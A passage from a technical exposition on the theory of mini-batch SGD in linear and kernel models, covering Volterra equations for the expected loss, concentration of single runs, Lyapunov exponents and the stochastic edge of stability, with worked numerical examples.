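The requirement can also be stated without eigenvectors, as the condition that the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix Θ²(I − ηΘ)^(2τ) is about the same for every example i. The noise from example i contributes to the loss τ steps later in proportion to this entry. At τ = 0 the entry is Σ_j Θ_ij², which measures how strongly a gradient step on example i moves all the predictions. The condition fails if a few examples have far longer feature vectors than the rest and also have unusual errors. Velikanov and colleagues give another sufficient condition, that the squared error on an example is statistically independent of the squared eigenvector entries for that example.

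Agarwala and Pennington tested the approximations on three kernels with D = 100 and B = 5, by comparing the learning rates at which the exact and the reduced equations begin to diverge:

- With independent Gaussian features, the reduced equations were accurate, even with 1/D in place of every entry of C.
- With the eigenvalues 1/(α² + 1) and random eigenvectors, the version with 1/D became less accurate, but the version with the actual C still worked. The largest eigenvalue is 1/2 and the next is 1/5, so under the high-dimensional rule the top mode receives about four fifths of all the noise. Its diagonal entry in C then matters.
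- For the third kernel they added random positive numbers to the diagonal, which concentrates the eigenvectors on individual examples. Even the version with the actual C failed. The exact equation diverged at learning rates at which the reduced one still converged, so the correlations between modes were no longer negligible.

In the second and third cases, the failed approximations underestimated the noise. A learning rate that looks safe under the high-dimensional rule may therefore be too high for data with a few dominant eigenvalues or localised eigenvectors.

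### A worked example

Take D = 100, B = 20 and η = 0.1, and let half of the eigenvalues be 2 and the other half 0.5. The noise factor is 1/20 − 1/100 = 0.04. Modes with the same eigenvalue obey the same rule, so it is enough to follow the part of the loss that belongs to each group, a for λ = 2 and b for λ = 0.5. With L = a + b, the rule becomes

a ← 0.64a + 0.08L and b ← 0.9025b + 0.005L.

The coefficient 0.08, for instance, is 0.04 × 0.1² × 50 × 2². The table starts from a loss of 1, divided equally between the two groups.

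| Step | Loss from λ = 2 | Loss from λ = 0.5 | Expected loss | Full-batch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.456 | 0.856 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.416 | 0.741 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.379 | 0.646 | 0.499 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.064 |

In full-batch descent, the fast group would account for only 0.1% of the loss after 20 steps. With mini-batches it still accounts for 30%, and this share stays nearly constant from then on. The remaining errors in the slow group produce sampling noise, most of which goes to the modes with large eigenvalues. This noise decays quickly in the fast modes, but each step adds more, so their loss can fall no faster than that of the slow group.

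### The matrix form

Agarwala writes the high-dimensional rule for the energies divided by their eigenvalues, p_α = q_α/λ_α. This quantity also has a meaning in parameter space. It is D times the expected squared distance between the parameters and a solution, measured along the corresponding eigenvector of the Hessian. The rule then reads p ← (A + B)p. To keep the letter B for the batch size, call the second matrix N:

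A = (I − ηΛ)² and N = (1/B − 1/D) η² Λ11ᵀΛ,

where 1 is the vector of D ones. A is diagonal and describes full-batch descent. N has a single non-zero eigenvalue, because all modes receive their noise from one number, the total energy.

Dividing by λ makes the matrix A + N symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. They are also nonnegative, because neither A nor N has a negative eigenvalue. The expected loss is therefore a sum of D terms, each of which grows or shrinks by a constant factor per step without alternating in sign.

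Agarwala gives the loss as 1ᵀΛp/D, which omits a factor of one half. The same paper defines L = |z|²/(2D), so the loss should be 1ᵀΛp/(2D). The omission does not affect the rule for p. The form with p assumes that the model can fit its targets. A mode with λ = 0 never loses its energy and keeps producing noise in the other modes, but p does not include that energy, so the rule for q is safer for underparameterised models.

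### From mode energies to a Volterra equation

All modes receive noise from the same source, so one can eliminate the individual energies and obtain an equation for the loss alone. Applying the rule t times to one mode gives

q_α(t) = (1 − ηλ_α)^(2t) q_α(0) + (1/B − 1/D) η²λ_α² Σ_s (1 − ηλ_α)^(2(t−1−s)) Q(s),

where s runs from 0 to t − 1. The first term is what remains of the initial energy. Each term in the sum is noise that entered at step s and then shrank over the t − 1 − s steps that followed. Now add up all modes, divide by 2D and use Q(s) = 2D L(s). With L for the expected loss, the result is

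L(t) = F(t) + Σ_s k(t − 1 − s) L(s),

F(t) = (1/2D) Σ_α (1 − ηλ_α)^(2t) q_α(0),

k(s) = (1/B − 1/D) η² Σ_α λ_α² (1 − ηλ_α)^(2s).

This is a discrete Volterra equation, in which the present value of a quantity depends on all its past values. Lee, Cheng and colleagues derive a more general form that includes momentum.

The forcing term F is the loss of full-batch descent, which has no noise, from the same starting point at the same learning rate. The memory kernel k describes how past noise affects the current loss. A loss of L(s) at step s creates noise that raises the loss by k(0)L(s) one step later, by k(1)L(s) two steps later, and so on. The memory kernel is a function of elapsed time and is a different kernel from the eNTK.

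In the worked example, k(0) = 0.085, k(1) = 0.056 and k(2) = 0.037. The loss after two steps is

L(2) = F(2) + k(1)L(0) + k(0)L(1) = 0.612 + 0.056 × 1 + 0.085 × 0.856 = 0.741,

which agrees with the table. The memory kernel first decays quickly, as the modes with λ = 2 shed their noise, and later more slowly, at the pace of the modes with λ = 0.5.

The present loss alone does not determine the next one, so the Volterra equation uses the entire history of the loss, together with F, which contains the initial energies. The mode equations need no history but require D numbers at every step. Both descriptions give identical results, but the mode equations are usually easier to compute with, while the Volterra equation makes long-run behaviour easier to analyze. For instance, the sum of k over all delays measures how close the noise is to making training diverge.

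F depends on the starting point and the targets, while k depends only on the eigenvalues, the learning rate, the batch size and D. Lee, Cheng and colleagues use random starting points and noisy targets, so the average initial energy of mode α is proportional to Rλ_α + R̃. R measures the initial error in the parameters, which appears mainly in modes with large eigenvalues. R̃ measures the noise in the targets, which is spread equally over all modes and so leaves more of the loss in the slow ones.

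### Notation and the small-batch limit

The papers on this model use different symbols for the same quantities. Both papers that use the Volterra equation write γ for a learning rate, not for the noise factor (D − B)/(B(D − 1)).

| Quantity | Paquette and colleagues | Lee, Cheng and colleagues | Agarwala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples D, parameters P | n, d | n, d | D, P |
| Batch size B | β | β | B |
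| Batch fraction B/D | β/n | ζ | B/D |
| Learning rate η | γβ/n | γζ | η |
| Eigenvalue λ | λ | σ² | λ |
| Unit of time | one pass over the data | one step | one step |

A learning rate of η = 0.1 with B = 20 and D = 100 thus corresponds to γ = 0.5 in the first two papers. With these substitutions, the factor γ²ζ(1 − ζ)/n in the equation of Lee, Cheng and colleagues becomes (1/B − 1/D)η². The symbol R also differs, since it is the squared distance between the initial and the true parameters for Paquette and colleagues, but on average D/P times that squared distance for Lee, Cheng and colleagues.

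Paquette and colleagues study batches that are a vanishing fraction of the training set. To take this limit, measure time in passes over the data, u = tB/D, and hold g = ηD/B fixed. With D = 100,000, B = 10 and g = 0.5, for example, η is only 0.00005. The factor (1 − ηλ)^(2t) then approaches e^(−2gλu), and the sum over past steps becomes an integral:

L(u) = F(u) + ∫₀ᵘ (g²/D) Σ_α λ_α² e^(−2gλ_α(u−v)) L(v) dv.

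The forcing term is now the loss under continuous gradient flow. The noise does not vanish, even though every step is tiny. Each step adds noise proportional to η²/B = g²B/D², and one pass contains D/B steps, so the total over a pass is proportional to g²/D for each mode. The integral equation can diverge because it includes this accumulated noise, whereas ordinary gradient flow on this model cannot.

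The batch size now appears in the equation only through g. Batches of 1 and 10 therefore produce the same loss after the same number of passes if the learning rate is ten times as high for the larger batch. This equivalence fails when B is a sizeable fraction of D. The noise factor 1/B − 1/D is then noticeably smaller than 1/B, and ηλ is no longer small, so the discrete factors (1 − ηλ)² differ from exponentials.

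## Why a single training run follows the average

The equations so far describe the loss averaged over all possible sequences of mini-batches, but engineers usually train a model only once, and a single run can differ greatly from the average. For example, if a number starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by either 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability, its expected square grows by a factor of (1.6² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.405 per step and reaches about 6 × 10¹⁴ after 100 steps. But a typical path contains about 50 multiplications of each kind, so it ends near (1.6 × 0.5)⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. Roughly 97% of paths end below their starting value.

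The large average comes from very rare paths. Those with about 91 multiplications by 1.6 contribute most, and the chance that a path has at least that many is about 2 in 10¹⁸. A simulation of a million paths would almost certainly include none of them, so its average square would fall far short of the true expectation.

SGD can behave the same way. Suppose a model has one parameter and two training examples with squared features 2.6 and 0.5, and one value of the parameter fits both targets exactly. With B = 1 and η = 1, a step on the first example multiplies the error in the parameter by 1 − 2.6 = −1.6, and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.5. The expected loss diverges, but in almost every run the loss goes to zero.

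### Two kinds of stability and the Lyapunov exponent

Training is mean-square stable if the expected squared residuals stay bounded from every starting point. It is almost surely stable if the residuals shrink to zero with probability 1. The one-parameter model is almost surely stable but not mean-square stable. The logarithm of its error is a sum of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers its average change per step approaches (ln 1.6 + ln 0.5)/2, or about −0.11. This long-run rate is called the Lyapunov exponent.

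With many residuals, each step multiplies z by a random matrix M_t = I − (η/β)ΘP_t. The logarithms no longer simply add up, because the effect of each matrix depends on the direction in which the earlier ones have left z. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, therefore use the whole product. In the notation used here, their exponent is

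ℓ = lim (1/t) E[log ‖M_{t−1} ⋯ M_1 M_0‖] as t → ∞,

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix M can lengthen a vector. A theorem of John Kingman guarantees that almost every sequence of batches gives the same long-run rate. The exponent depends only on the eNTK, the learning rate and the batch size.

For SGD with B = 1 on a general smooth model, Chemnitz and Engel prove that the sign of ℓ determines which global minima training can reach. If ℓ is negative at a minimum, SGD has a positive probability of converging to a point in any neighbourhood of it, however small. If ℓ is positive, the minimum has a neighbourhood in which SGD converges with probability zero. The proof assumes that the gradients of the outputs on different examples are linearly independent and excludes some special cases, such as gradients that split into two mutually orthogonal groups. In a linear model, J is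 constant, so ℓ is the same at every minimum. In a neural network, ℓ can vary between minima, and SGD may converge to some that are unstable in the mean-square sense.

The reverse cannot happen in the long run. If the expected squared residuals shrink exponentially, ℓ is negative, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Almost-sure stability is therefore the weaker property, and it allows large temporary increases in error. In the one-parameter model, somewhat under 1% of runs reach an error more than 1,000 times the initial one, and so a loss more than a million times the initial loss, before they converge. In a neural network, such an increase could take the parameters far outside the region where a linear approximation holds.

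### Averaging within one run

In the one-parameter model, the loss depends on a single number, so an unlucky series of draws multiplies the whole loss. In a large problem, the loss is an average over many residuals, and the draws that make some of them unusually large leave others unusually small.

The earlier case of orthogonal examples shows the effect. With D = 100, B = 5, λ = 1 and η = 0.05, each step sets five residuals to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If all residuals start with equal size, the loss is proportional to the number of examples that no batch has yet included. After 14 steps this number averages about 49, with a standard deviation of 2.7, or 5.6% of the average. When D and B are a hundred times larger, at 10,000 and 500, the same share of examples remains on average, but the standard deviation is only 0.56% of the average, a tenth of what it was.

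Two theorems establish such concentration for examples that interact. Both assume the targets come from a "true" linear model plus independent noise, and both compare a single run's loss with the solution of the Volterra equation.

For small batches, Paquette and colleagues prove that the largest difference between the two curves over any fixed number of passes through the data converges to zero in probability as D grows. Lee, Cheng and colleagues cover batches that are a fixed fraction of the dataset, with or without momentum. Their theorem gives a rate of convergence. For some constant C > 0, the largest difference over a fixed number of steps is below D^(−C), except with a probability that falls faster than any power of 1/D.

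The table lists the assumptions, without momentum and in the notation used here.

| | Small batches | Fixed batch fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | at most D^(1/5−δ) for some δ > 0 | βD for a fixed β > 0 |
| Data matrix J | orthogonally invariant on both sides | orthogonally invariant on the left |
| Dimensions and eigenvalues | P/D approaches a positive constant; the eigenvalues approach a fixed, bounded distribution, and the largest approaches its upper end | the equation uses the eigenvalues of the actual matrix |
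| Initial error in the parameters | any fixed vector of a given length | independent of J |
| Noise in the targets | independent, mean zero, no very large values | independent of J and across examples, mean zero |
| Learning rate | (ηD/B) × mean eigenvalue of Θ < 2 | ηλ_max < 1 |
| Duration | fixed number of passes | fixed number of steps |

### What the assumptions mean

A random matrix J is orthogonally invariant on the left if OJ has the same distribution as J for every D × D rotation or reflection O. Multiplying by O replaces each example with a weighted mixture of all the examples, so left invariance means that no example or group of examples is special. It also makes the eigenvectors of the eNTK uniformly random. Similarly, invariance on the right means that no direction in parameter space is special.

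Independent Gaussian entries satisfy both conditions. Left invariance also allows Gaussian features that are correlated or have unequal variances. Two-sided invariance still allows any set of eigenvalues, because one can choose them first and then draw both sets of eigenvectors at random. Real data satisfy neither condition exactly. A rotation of a set of photographs would produce superpositions of thousands of images, some with negative weights, which do not look like photographs.

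The starting point must be independent of the data. If the initial error were chosen with knowledge of J, the initial residual could be concentrated on a single example. The loss would then barely change until a batch included that example, and the time of the drop would vary from run to run however large D was. If the starting point is independent of a left-invariant J, the initial residuals are spread over all the examples.

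The fixed-fraction theorem needs slightly more than independence, because the forcing term of Lee, Cheng and colleagues also requires the initial parameter error to have the same expected size along every eigenvector of the Hessian. This condition fails if the features have unequal variances and the error lies entirely along one of them. An error in a random direction, as in their Gaussian simulations, satisfies it.

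The small-batch condition keeps the learning rate below the point where sampling noise makes the loss diverge. The fixed-fraction theorem instead requires ηλ_max < 1, which is half the deterministic edge of stability, and noise can still make the loss grow under this condition. The theorem applies even then, so in a sufficiently large problem of this kind, the loss of a single run grows along with the expected loss over any fixed number of steps, unlike in a typical run of the one-parameter model.

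### How the proofs work

Both proofs begin with a change of basis. Let a_α = v_α·z be the component of the residuals along eigenvector α in one particular run, without any averaging. Given the current residuals, the next value of a_α² is its expected value plus a remainder:

a_α² ← (1 − ηλ_α)² a_α² + γη²λ_α² (D Σ_i V_iα² z_i² − a_α²) + m_α.

The first two terms are the predictable drift. They have the same form as the exact equation for the mode energy, but contain this run's residuals instead of averages over runs. The remainder m_α depends on which examples the batch contains, and its mean is zero whatever happened in earlier steps. The accumulated remainders form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value.

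Paquette and colleagues carry out this split in continuous time, with updates at random times, averaging D/B updates per pass. This simplifies the calculus and doesn't change the limit, because the number of updates in a given period is almost deterministic when D/B is large. Lee, Cheng and colleagues work directly with the discrete steps.

The key lemma from the previous section then removes the eigenvectors from the drift by replacing V_iα² with 1/D. The bracket becomes |z|² − a_α², so the noise that enters each mode depends on the run's current loss. Solving for the modes and adding them up gives the Volterra equation for that loss, plus error terms. Paquette and colleagues point out that, with B = 1 and noise-free targets, replacing V_iα² with 1/D is the only approximation needed for the expected loss. The remainders m_α matter only for the claim about single runs.

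A rough estimate shows why the remainders are small. With B = 1, a single step changes the loss by order 1/D. The unpredictable parts of these changes have random signs, so over the D steps of one pass they add up to about √D × 1/D = 1/√D. At a fixed batch fraction, each step is much larger, but the batch is a large sample of the residuals, so its effect differs from its expected value by only about 1/√D.

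Both counts fail if a few residuals dominate the loss, so most of the technical work goes into bounding the largest residual. Random eigenvectors help because a step on one example changes each of the others only slightly and with varying signs, so errors do not accumulate on any one example. In the small-batch proof, the largest squared residual stays below B × D^ε for any small ε > 0, with overwhelming probability, as long as the total loss stays under control. The proof requires batches smaller than D^(1/5), which is only 10 for 100,000 examples. Paquette and colleagues expect this restriction to be a limitation of their method.

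The fixed-fraction proof uses inequalities for sampling without repetition, which guarantee that a batch represents the whole set well if no single term is too large. The proof bounds the largest residual by D^a, with a below 1/4. This exponent must increase slightly at each step of the argument, which is one reason the number of steps must stay fixed as D grows.

The last step is to show that small errors in the Volterra equation cause only small errors in its solution. Over a fixed period, this holds for any bounded memory kernel. If the kernel's values add up to less than 1, the effect is easy to bound. With a sum of 0.5, for instance, an error of at most 0.01 in the forcing term changes the loss by at most 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.01 + …, or 0.02.

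### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem covers training times that grow with the size of the problem. This matters because the theorems concern the absolute difference between the curves, so once the loss is smaller than D^(−C), a run can deviate from the predicted curve by a large factor without violating the theorem.

In the orthogonal example with D = 100, the expected loss falls by 5% per step forever. After 200 steps, more than 99% of runs have included every example at least once, so their loss is exactly zero. The few remaining runs account for the entire expected loss. With D = 10,000 and the same batch fraction, this stage arrives only about 90 steps later. A typical run therefore follows the average in relative terms for a period that grows with the logarithm of D. If the feature vectors and the initial error point in random directions, the example satisfies every assumption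 of the fixed-fraction theorem.

For a fixed dataset and unlimited time, the Lyapunov exponent determines how fast a typical run decays. In this example, the exponent is minus infinity. When training examples interact, each step spreads errors over the whole training set again, so a run may follow the average for much longer, but the theorems do not prove this.

Neither theorem covers batch sizes between the two ranges. Batches of 1,000 from a dataset of a million are too large for the first theorem, and if B grows like √D, the batch fraction shrinks to zero, so the second does not apply either. Neither theorem establishes how large D must be in practice, so the evidence on problems of realistic size comes from simulations.

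### Simulations

Paquette and colleagues tested their equation with D = 1,000 on independent Gaussian features and on the outputs of a hidden layer with random, frozen weights. The second kind of data does not satisfy orthogonal invariance. For both, the Volterra curve overlapped the loss of SGD, averaged over ten runs, at every learning rate they tried. The results were similar with fewer parameters than examples and with more.

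To show this concentration, Lee, Cheng and colleagues ran SGD with momentum 30 times at each of several problem sizes. They used Gaussian features, twice as many parameters as examples, and half the dataset in each batch. As D grew, the band containing the middle 80% of runs narrowed around the Volterra solution. Sampling noise had a substantial effect in this test. The formula in their paper gives a memory kernel that sums to about 0.2, where 0 would mean no noise and 1 would mean divergence.

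In another experiment, a linear model was trained to distinguish odd from even digits in the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixel values as features and targets of 0.5 and −0.5. The predicted curve closely tracked ten runs, even though these data are not orthogonally invariant and the model has far too few parameters to fit every target.

The main MNIST test provides limited evidence about noise because each batch contained 30,000 images. If the run met the paper's learning-rate condition, the memory kernel summed to at most 0.0025, so almost the entire curve came from the noise-free forcing term. That term also needs two constants, one for the initial parameter error and one for the noise in the targets. These constants are inputs to the comparison because MNIST has no known "true" parameters from which to calculate them. The test supports using the equation on real data, but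 the Gaussian and random-feature simulations are a better test of whether it handles sampling noise correctly.

### Comparison with stochastic differential equations

Another common approach models SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds continuous Gaussian noise to gradient flow. The usual justification for the SDE takes the learning rate to zero. The concentration theorems instead apply as the problem size grows, and in the fixed-fraction theorem the learning rate stays fixed.

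In the one-parameter model, the SDE approximation fails at a large learning rate. At η = 1, the expected squared error of SGD grows by a factor of 1.405 per step. An SDE with the same average gradient and noise variance predicts that the error shrinks to 0.14 of its value over the same time, because continuous flow cannot overshoot. At η = 0.1, the factors are 0.725 for SGD and 0.742 for the SDE, so the approximation is reasonable.

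Paquette and colleagues compared two versions of the model in simulations. The simpler one, which gives the noise a constant strength, deviated noticeably from SGD at every learning rate, even with the best-fitting noise strength. Constant noise does not fade as the residuals shrink, so this version cannot settle at zero loss.

The other version, the stochastic modified equation, recalculates the covariance of the gradients at each point. Its average loss matches the Volterra equation in the limit of large D, and in the simulations it fitted SGD well at small learning rates, but it greatly overestimated how much the loss varies between runs. Paquette and colleagues also note that deriving convergence rates from it is an open problem, whereas standard results give them for the Volterra equation. A later SDE model, homogenised SGD, avoids the overestimated variation and concentrates around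 the deterministic curve, and it needs weaker assumptions about the data.

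## When sampling noise makes training diverge

In the earlier case of orthogonal examples, full-batch descent converges for ηλ up to 2, but with batches of 5 out of 100 examples the expected loss grows once ηλ exceeds 0.1. Agarwala and Pennington call such a threshold the stochastic edge of stability. At this learning rate, sampling noise alone stops the expected squared residuals from shrinking, even though ηλ_max is below 2. The largest eigenvalue of T, the D² × D² matrix that advances the second moments by one step, then equals 1.

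The threshold is where the mean square starts to diverge, but typical runs can stay bounded somewhat beyond it. For a single direction with weak noise, the mean-square limit on curvature lies below 2/η. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) puts the limit for typical runs about the same distance above 2/η.

### The noise kernel norm

The largest eigenvalue of T takes a lot of computation to find and is a poor gauge of how close training is to the edge. With the Gaussian features used before (D = 100, P = 120) and B = 5, the slowest mode keeps this eigenvalue between 0.998 and 1 at every learning rate below the edge. The eigenvalue also does not show whether noise or overshooting causes a divergence.

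Agarwala and Pennington therefore define another quantity, the noise kernel norm K. They start from the reduced rule p ← (A + N)p for the mode energies divided by their eigenvalues. The full-batch part is A = (I − ηΛ)². For general eigenvectors the noise part is N = (1/B − 1/D) η² Λ(DC)Λ, where C is the coupling matrix, and DC becomes 11ᵀ if the eigenvectors are delocalised. Then

K = the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹N.

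With a single mode, A and N would be numbers a and n, and K would be n/(1 − a). This ratio is the energy that noise adds in one step divided by the energy that a full-batch step removes. Training converges if a + n < 1, which is the same as K < 1.

Agarwala and Pennington prove that this carries over to matrices. If all eigenvalues λ are positive, the reduced dynamics converge to zero from every starting point exactly when two conditions hold:

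- the noise-free part is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of A is below 1, or ηλ_max < 2;
- K < 1.

The proof can be short. A + N is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the energies vanish exactly when its largest eigenvalue is below 1, or equivalently when I − A − N is positive definite. Since N has no negative eigenvalues, I − A must then be positive definite too. Multiplying I − A − N on both sides by (I − A)^(−1/2) preserves positive definiteness and gives

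I − (I − A)^(−1/2) N (I − A)^(−1/2).

The matrix after the minus sign has the same eigenvalues as (I − A)⁻¹N, so the condition becomes K < 1.

For finite D, the exact coefficients subtract a further γη²Λ² from A, with γ = (D − B)/(B(D − 1)) as before. This makes entries of A with ηλ near 1 negative, which violates an assumption in Agarwala and Pennington's proof. The theorem still holds in the form given here because no entry of A + N is negative. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the eigenvalue of A + N with the largest absolute value is therefore positive, and the rest of the proof remains valid.

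### The formula in high dimensions

If the eigenvectors are delocalised, N is a column vector times a row vector. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹N then has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals the sum of its diagonal entries. The diagonal entries of I − A are 1 − (1 − ηλ)² = ηλ(2 − ηλ), so

K = (1/B − 1/D) Σ_α η²λ_α² / (ηλ_α(2 − ηλ_α)) = (1/B − 1/D) Σ_α ηλ_α/(2 − ηλ_α).

Summing the Volterra equation's memory kernel k(s) over all delays also gives exactly K. For each mode, this requires summing the geometric series 1 + (1 − ηλ)² + (1 − ηλ)⁴ + …, which equals 1/(ηλ(2 − ηλ)).

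One unit of loss at any step therefore creates sampling noise that adds K units of loss over all later steps. In the earlier example with D = 100, B = 20, η = 0.1 and eigenvalues of 2 and 0.5, K is 0.27. The added loss creates more noise, so each unit of loss in the forcing term F eventually produces 1 + K + K² + … = 1/(1 − K) units in total, or 1.38 in this example.

The threshold at K = 1 also follows from the Volterra equation. Adding up both sides over all steps gives

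Σ L = Σ F + K Σ L.

If K < 1, the total loss over the run is Σ F/(1 − K). This is finite for a model that can fit its targets, so the loss goes to zero. If K ≥ 1, no finite total satisfies the equation, and the loss does not go to zero. Mathematicians call equations of this type renewal equations and also use them to describe populations, where K is the average number of offspring.

If the model cannot fit all its targets, F levels off at a positive value F∞, the lowest loss the model can reach. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, prove that a renewal equation whose forcing term stays between two positive bounds has a bounded solution exactly when its kernel sums to less than 1. Lee, Cheng and colleagues add that the loss of SGD then settles at F∞/(1 − K). At K = 0.5, SGD with a constant learning rate ends at twice the lowest possible loss.

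In their main text, Agarwala and Pennington write the high-dimensional formula with 1/B instead of 1/B − 1/D, which drops a factor of 1 − β. Several formulas in their appendix keep the factor. The difference is only 5% for B = 5 and D = 100, but without the factor the formula gives a positive K at B = D, where K should be zero because there is no sampling noise.

### One eigenvalue or the whole spectrum

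If ηλ is far below 2 for every mode, each term of the sum is close to ηλ/2. For small batches this gives

K ≈ η tr(Θ)/(2B).

The trace of Θ is the average squared length of the examples' gradients, so the estimate requires no eigenvalues. Agarwala and Pennington state the estimate correctly in their main text but omit the factor of one half in their appendix. When ηλ ≤ 1, the term ηλ/(2 − ηλ) lies between ηλ/2 and ηλ, so the estimate without the one half is an upper bound on K. Lee, Cheng and colleagues use this bound, with the factor 1 − β included, as a sufficient condition for convergence.

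The deterministic edge depends only on the largest eigenvalue, whatever the batch size, while the stochastic edge depends on all the eigenvalues because every mode contributes to K. A mode with ηλ = 1, which full-batch descent would remove in a single step, contributes about 1/B, so roughly B such modes are enough to make training diverge, as are many slower modes. In the orthogonal case with D = 100, B = 5 and ηλ = 0.1, the sum is 0.19 × 100 × 0.1/1.9 = 1, which matches the exact threshold.

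Divergence also takes a different form at the two edges. Just above the deterministic edge, full-batch descent amplifies one mode while all the others converge. At the stochastic edge, noise adds as much energy to each mode as the mode loses, and the mode's share of the loss approaches its term in K, (1/B − 1/D)ηλ/(2 − ηλ). Above the stochastic edge, all modes eventually grow at the same rate because the noise in every mode depends on the total loss.

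At small batches, K depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio η/B, so doubling both leaves K almost unchanged. Two papers from 2018 had already found this pattern without using K. They showed that the largest stable learning rate for least squares grows linearly with the batch size up to a critical batch size, as Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*.

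### A numerical example

For D = 100, P = 120, B = 5 and independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the deterministic edge is at η = 2/4.39 = 0.456.

For this spectrum the stochastic edge has a closed form. Let w be the average of ηλ/(2 − ηλ) over all eigenvalues. The Marchenko–Pastur law implies that

w + (P/D)/w = 2/η − 1 − P/D.

Since K = (D/B − 1)w, the condition K = 1 means w = β/(1 − β). Substituting this and simplifying gives

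1/η = P/(2B) + 1/(2(1 − β)).

With the numbers above, 1/η = 12 + 0.526, so the stochastic edge is at η = 0.080. The deterministic edge is almost six times as high. At the stochastic edge, ηλ_max is only 0.35, and the mode with the largest eigenvalue accounts for about 4% of the loss.

The trace of Θ is about 120 here, so the small-step estimate reproduces the first term, P/(2B), but omits the second. It puts the edge at 1/12 = 0.083, which is 4% too high. The estimate also omits the factor 1 − β, and the two errors partly cancel, so including that factor alone would make the estimate worse, at 0.088. The shortened formula with 1/B gives 0.076.

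| Batch size | Stochastic edge | Trace estimate | Deterministic edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0165 | 0.0167 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.456 |
| 20 | 0.276 | 0.333 | 0.456 |
| 50 | 0.455 | 0.833 | 0.456 |

The trace estimate is accurate for small batches but useless at B = 50, where it lies far above the deterministic edge. The closed form applies up to about B = 52. For larger batches, K stays below 1 up to the deterministic edge in the limit of large D. But in any finite problem with B < D, the largest eigenvalue's term goes to infinity as ηλ_max approaches 2, so K reaches 1 slightly before that point.

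### Three tests of the approximations

Agarwala and Pennington also ran SGD on the three kernels described earlier, for 10,000 steps at many learning rates. For all three, the loss began to diverge at the learning rate where the largest eigenvalue of T crossed 1. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel was still well below 2/η there, so noise caused the divergence. K computed with the actual C also predicted this learning rate for the flat and dispersed spectra, but not for localised eigenvectors. The high-dimensional formula was accurate only for the flat spectrum.

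The eigenvalues of the dispersed kernel show how large the errors can be. The largest is 0.5, so the deterministic edge is at η = 4. The trace is about 1.07, so the trace estimate puts the stochastic edge at 9.4, which is impossible because it exceeds the deterministic edge. The high-dimensional formula gives 3.2. Using the average diagonal entries of C for random eigenvectors lowers the edge to about 2.8, because these entries return more of the top mode's noise to that mode.

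The formula errs in this direction for every kernel. C is symmetric, has no negative eigenvalues, and has rows that sum to 1, so C − 11ᵀ/D has no negative eigenvalues either. Replacing C with 11ᵀ/D can therefore only lower K. The trace estimate lowers K further because it replaces 2 − ηλ with 2.

Localised eigenvectors can make the high-dimensional formula greatly overestimate the learning rate at which training diverges. Suppose that the feature vectors are orthogonal and that one example has λ = 1 while the others have eigenvalues close to zero. The expected loss on that example grows once η exceeds 2β = 0.1, but the formula gives a threshold of 1.68. All the noise from this example returns to the same mode, whereas the formula assumes that it spreads over all 100 modes.

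K with the actual C gives the correct value of 0.1 in this case. Complete localisation causes no error because K ignores only the correlations between different modes, and the coefficients of those correlations are zero when each eigenvector is nonzero on only one example. When an eigenvector is spread unevenly over a few examples, each coefficient is a sum of too few terms for them to cancel as they do for random eigenvectors, so the correlations add noise that K omits.

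Two examples are enough to produce the effect. One case is a training set of many unrelated pairs, trained with small batches, in which each pair's kernel has eigenvalues in the ratio 1 to 0.3 and eigenvectors at 22.5° to the example axes. Solving the exact equations for one pair puts the stochastic edge about 8% below the learning rate at which K = 1. Training became unstable at K well below 1 in Agarwala and Pennington's third test, where each eigenvector can overlap with many others.

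### The exact condition in parameter space

Mulayoff and Michaeli give an exact mean-square threshold that requires no assumption about the eigenvectors. Let x_i be the feature vector of example i, H_i = x_i x_iᵀ the Hessian of its loss, and H the average of all the H_i. If the model can fit every example, the squared error in the parameters stays bounded exactly when η ≤ η*, where

2/η* = max over M of [(1 − γ) tr(MHMH) + (γ/D) Σ_i tr(MH_iMH_i)] / tr(HM²).

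Here M ranges over all symmetric P × P matrices for which the denominator is not zero. Earlier work allowed only matrices without negative eigenvalues, since M represents the second moments of the parameter error. This constraint made the problem hard to solve. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that at least one matrix without negative eigenvalues always attains the unconstrained maximum, so the constraint can be dropped. Finding the threshold therefore reduces to finding the largest eigenvalue of a P² × P² matrix.

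For an overparameterised linear model, η* is also the learning rate at which the largest eigenvalue of T reaches 1, because the residuals determine the part of the parameter error that can change. The parameter-space condition also applies near a minimum of a non-linear model, but its matrices are too large to use for a model with millions of parameters. They already have 14,400 rows for P = 120, compared with 10,000 for T at D = 100.

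The formula is still useful for large models, because any particular choice of M gives an upper bound on η*. Choosing the identity matrix gives

η* ≤ 2 tr(H) / [(1 − γ) Σ_α λ_α² + (γ/D) Σ_i |x_i|⁴].

In the Gaussian example, with average values for the sums, the bound is 0.0794. The high-dimensional formula gave 0.0798, which slightly overestimates the edge at D = 100. The fourth powers agree with an older result. According to Meterez and colleagues, Défossez and Bach showed in 2015 that the threshold for B = 1 depends on the fourth moment of the data.

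The same bound explains why the trace estimate is too high. The average of |x_i|² is tr(Θ), and the average of |x_i|⁴ is at least the square of that, so η* ≤ 2/(γ tr(Θ)) for every kernel, whatever its eigenvectors. If γη tr(Θ)/2 exceeds 1, the expected squared residuals grow without limit for at least some starting points.

For a kernel with one dominant eigenvalue, a better choice is M = vvᵀ, where v is the top eigenvector of H. The bound then becomes

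1/η* ≥ λ_max/2 + γ Var/(2λ_max),

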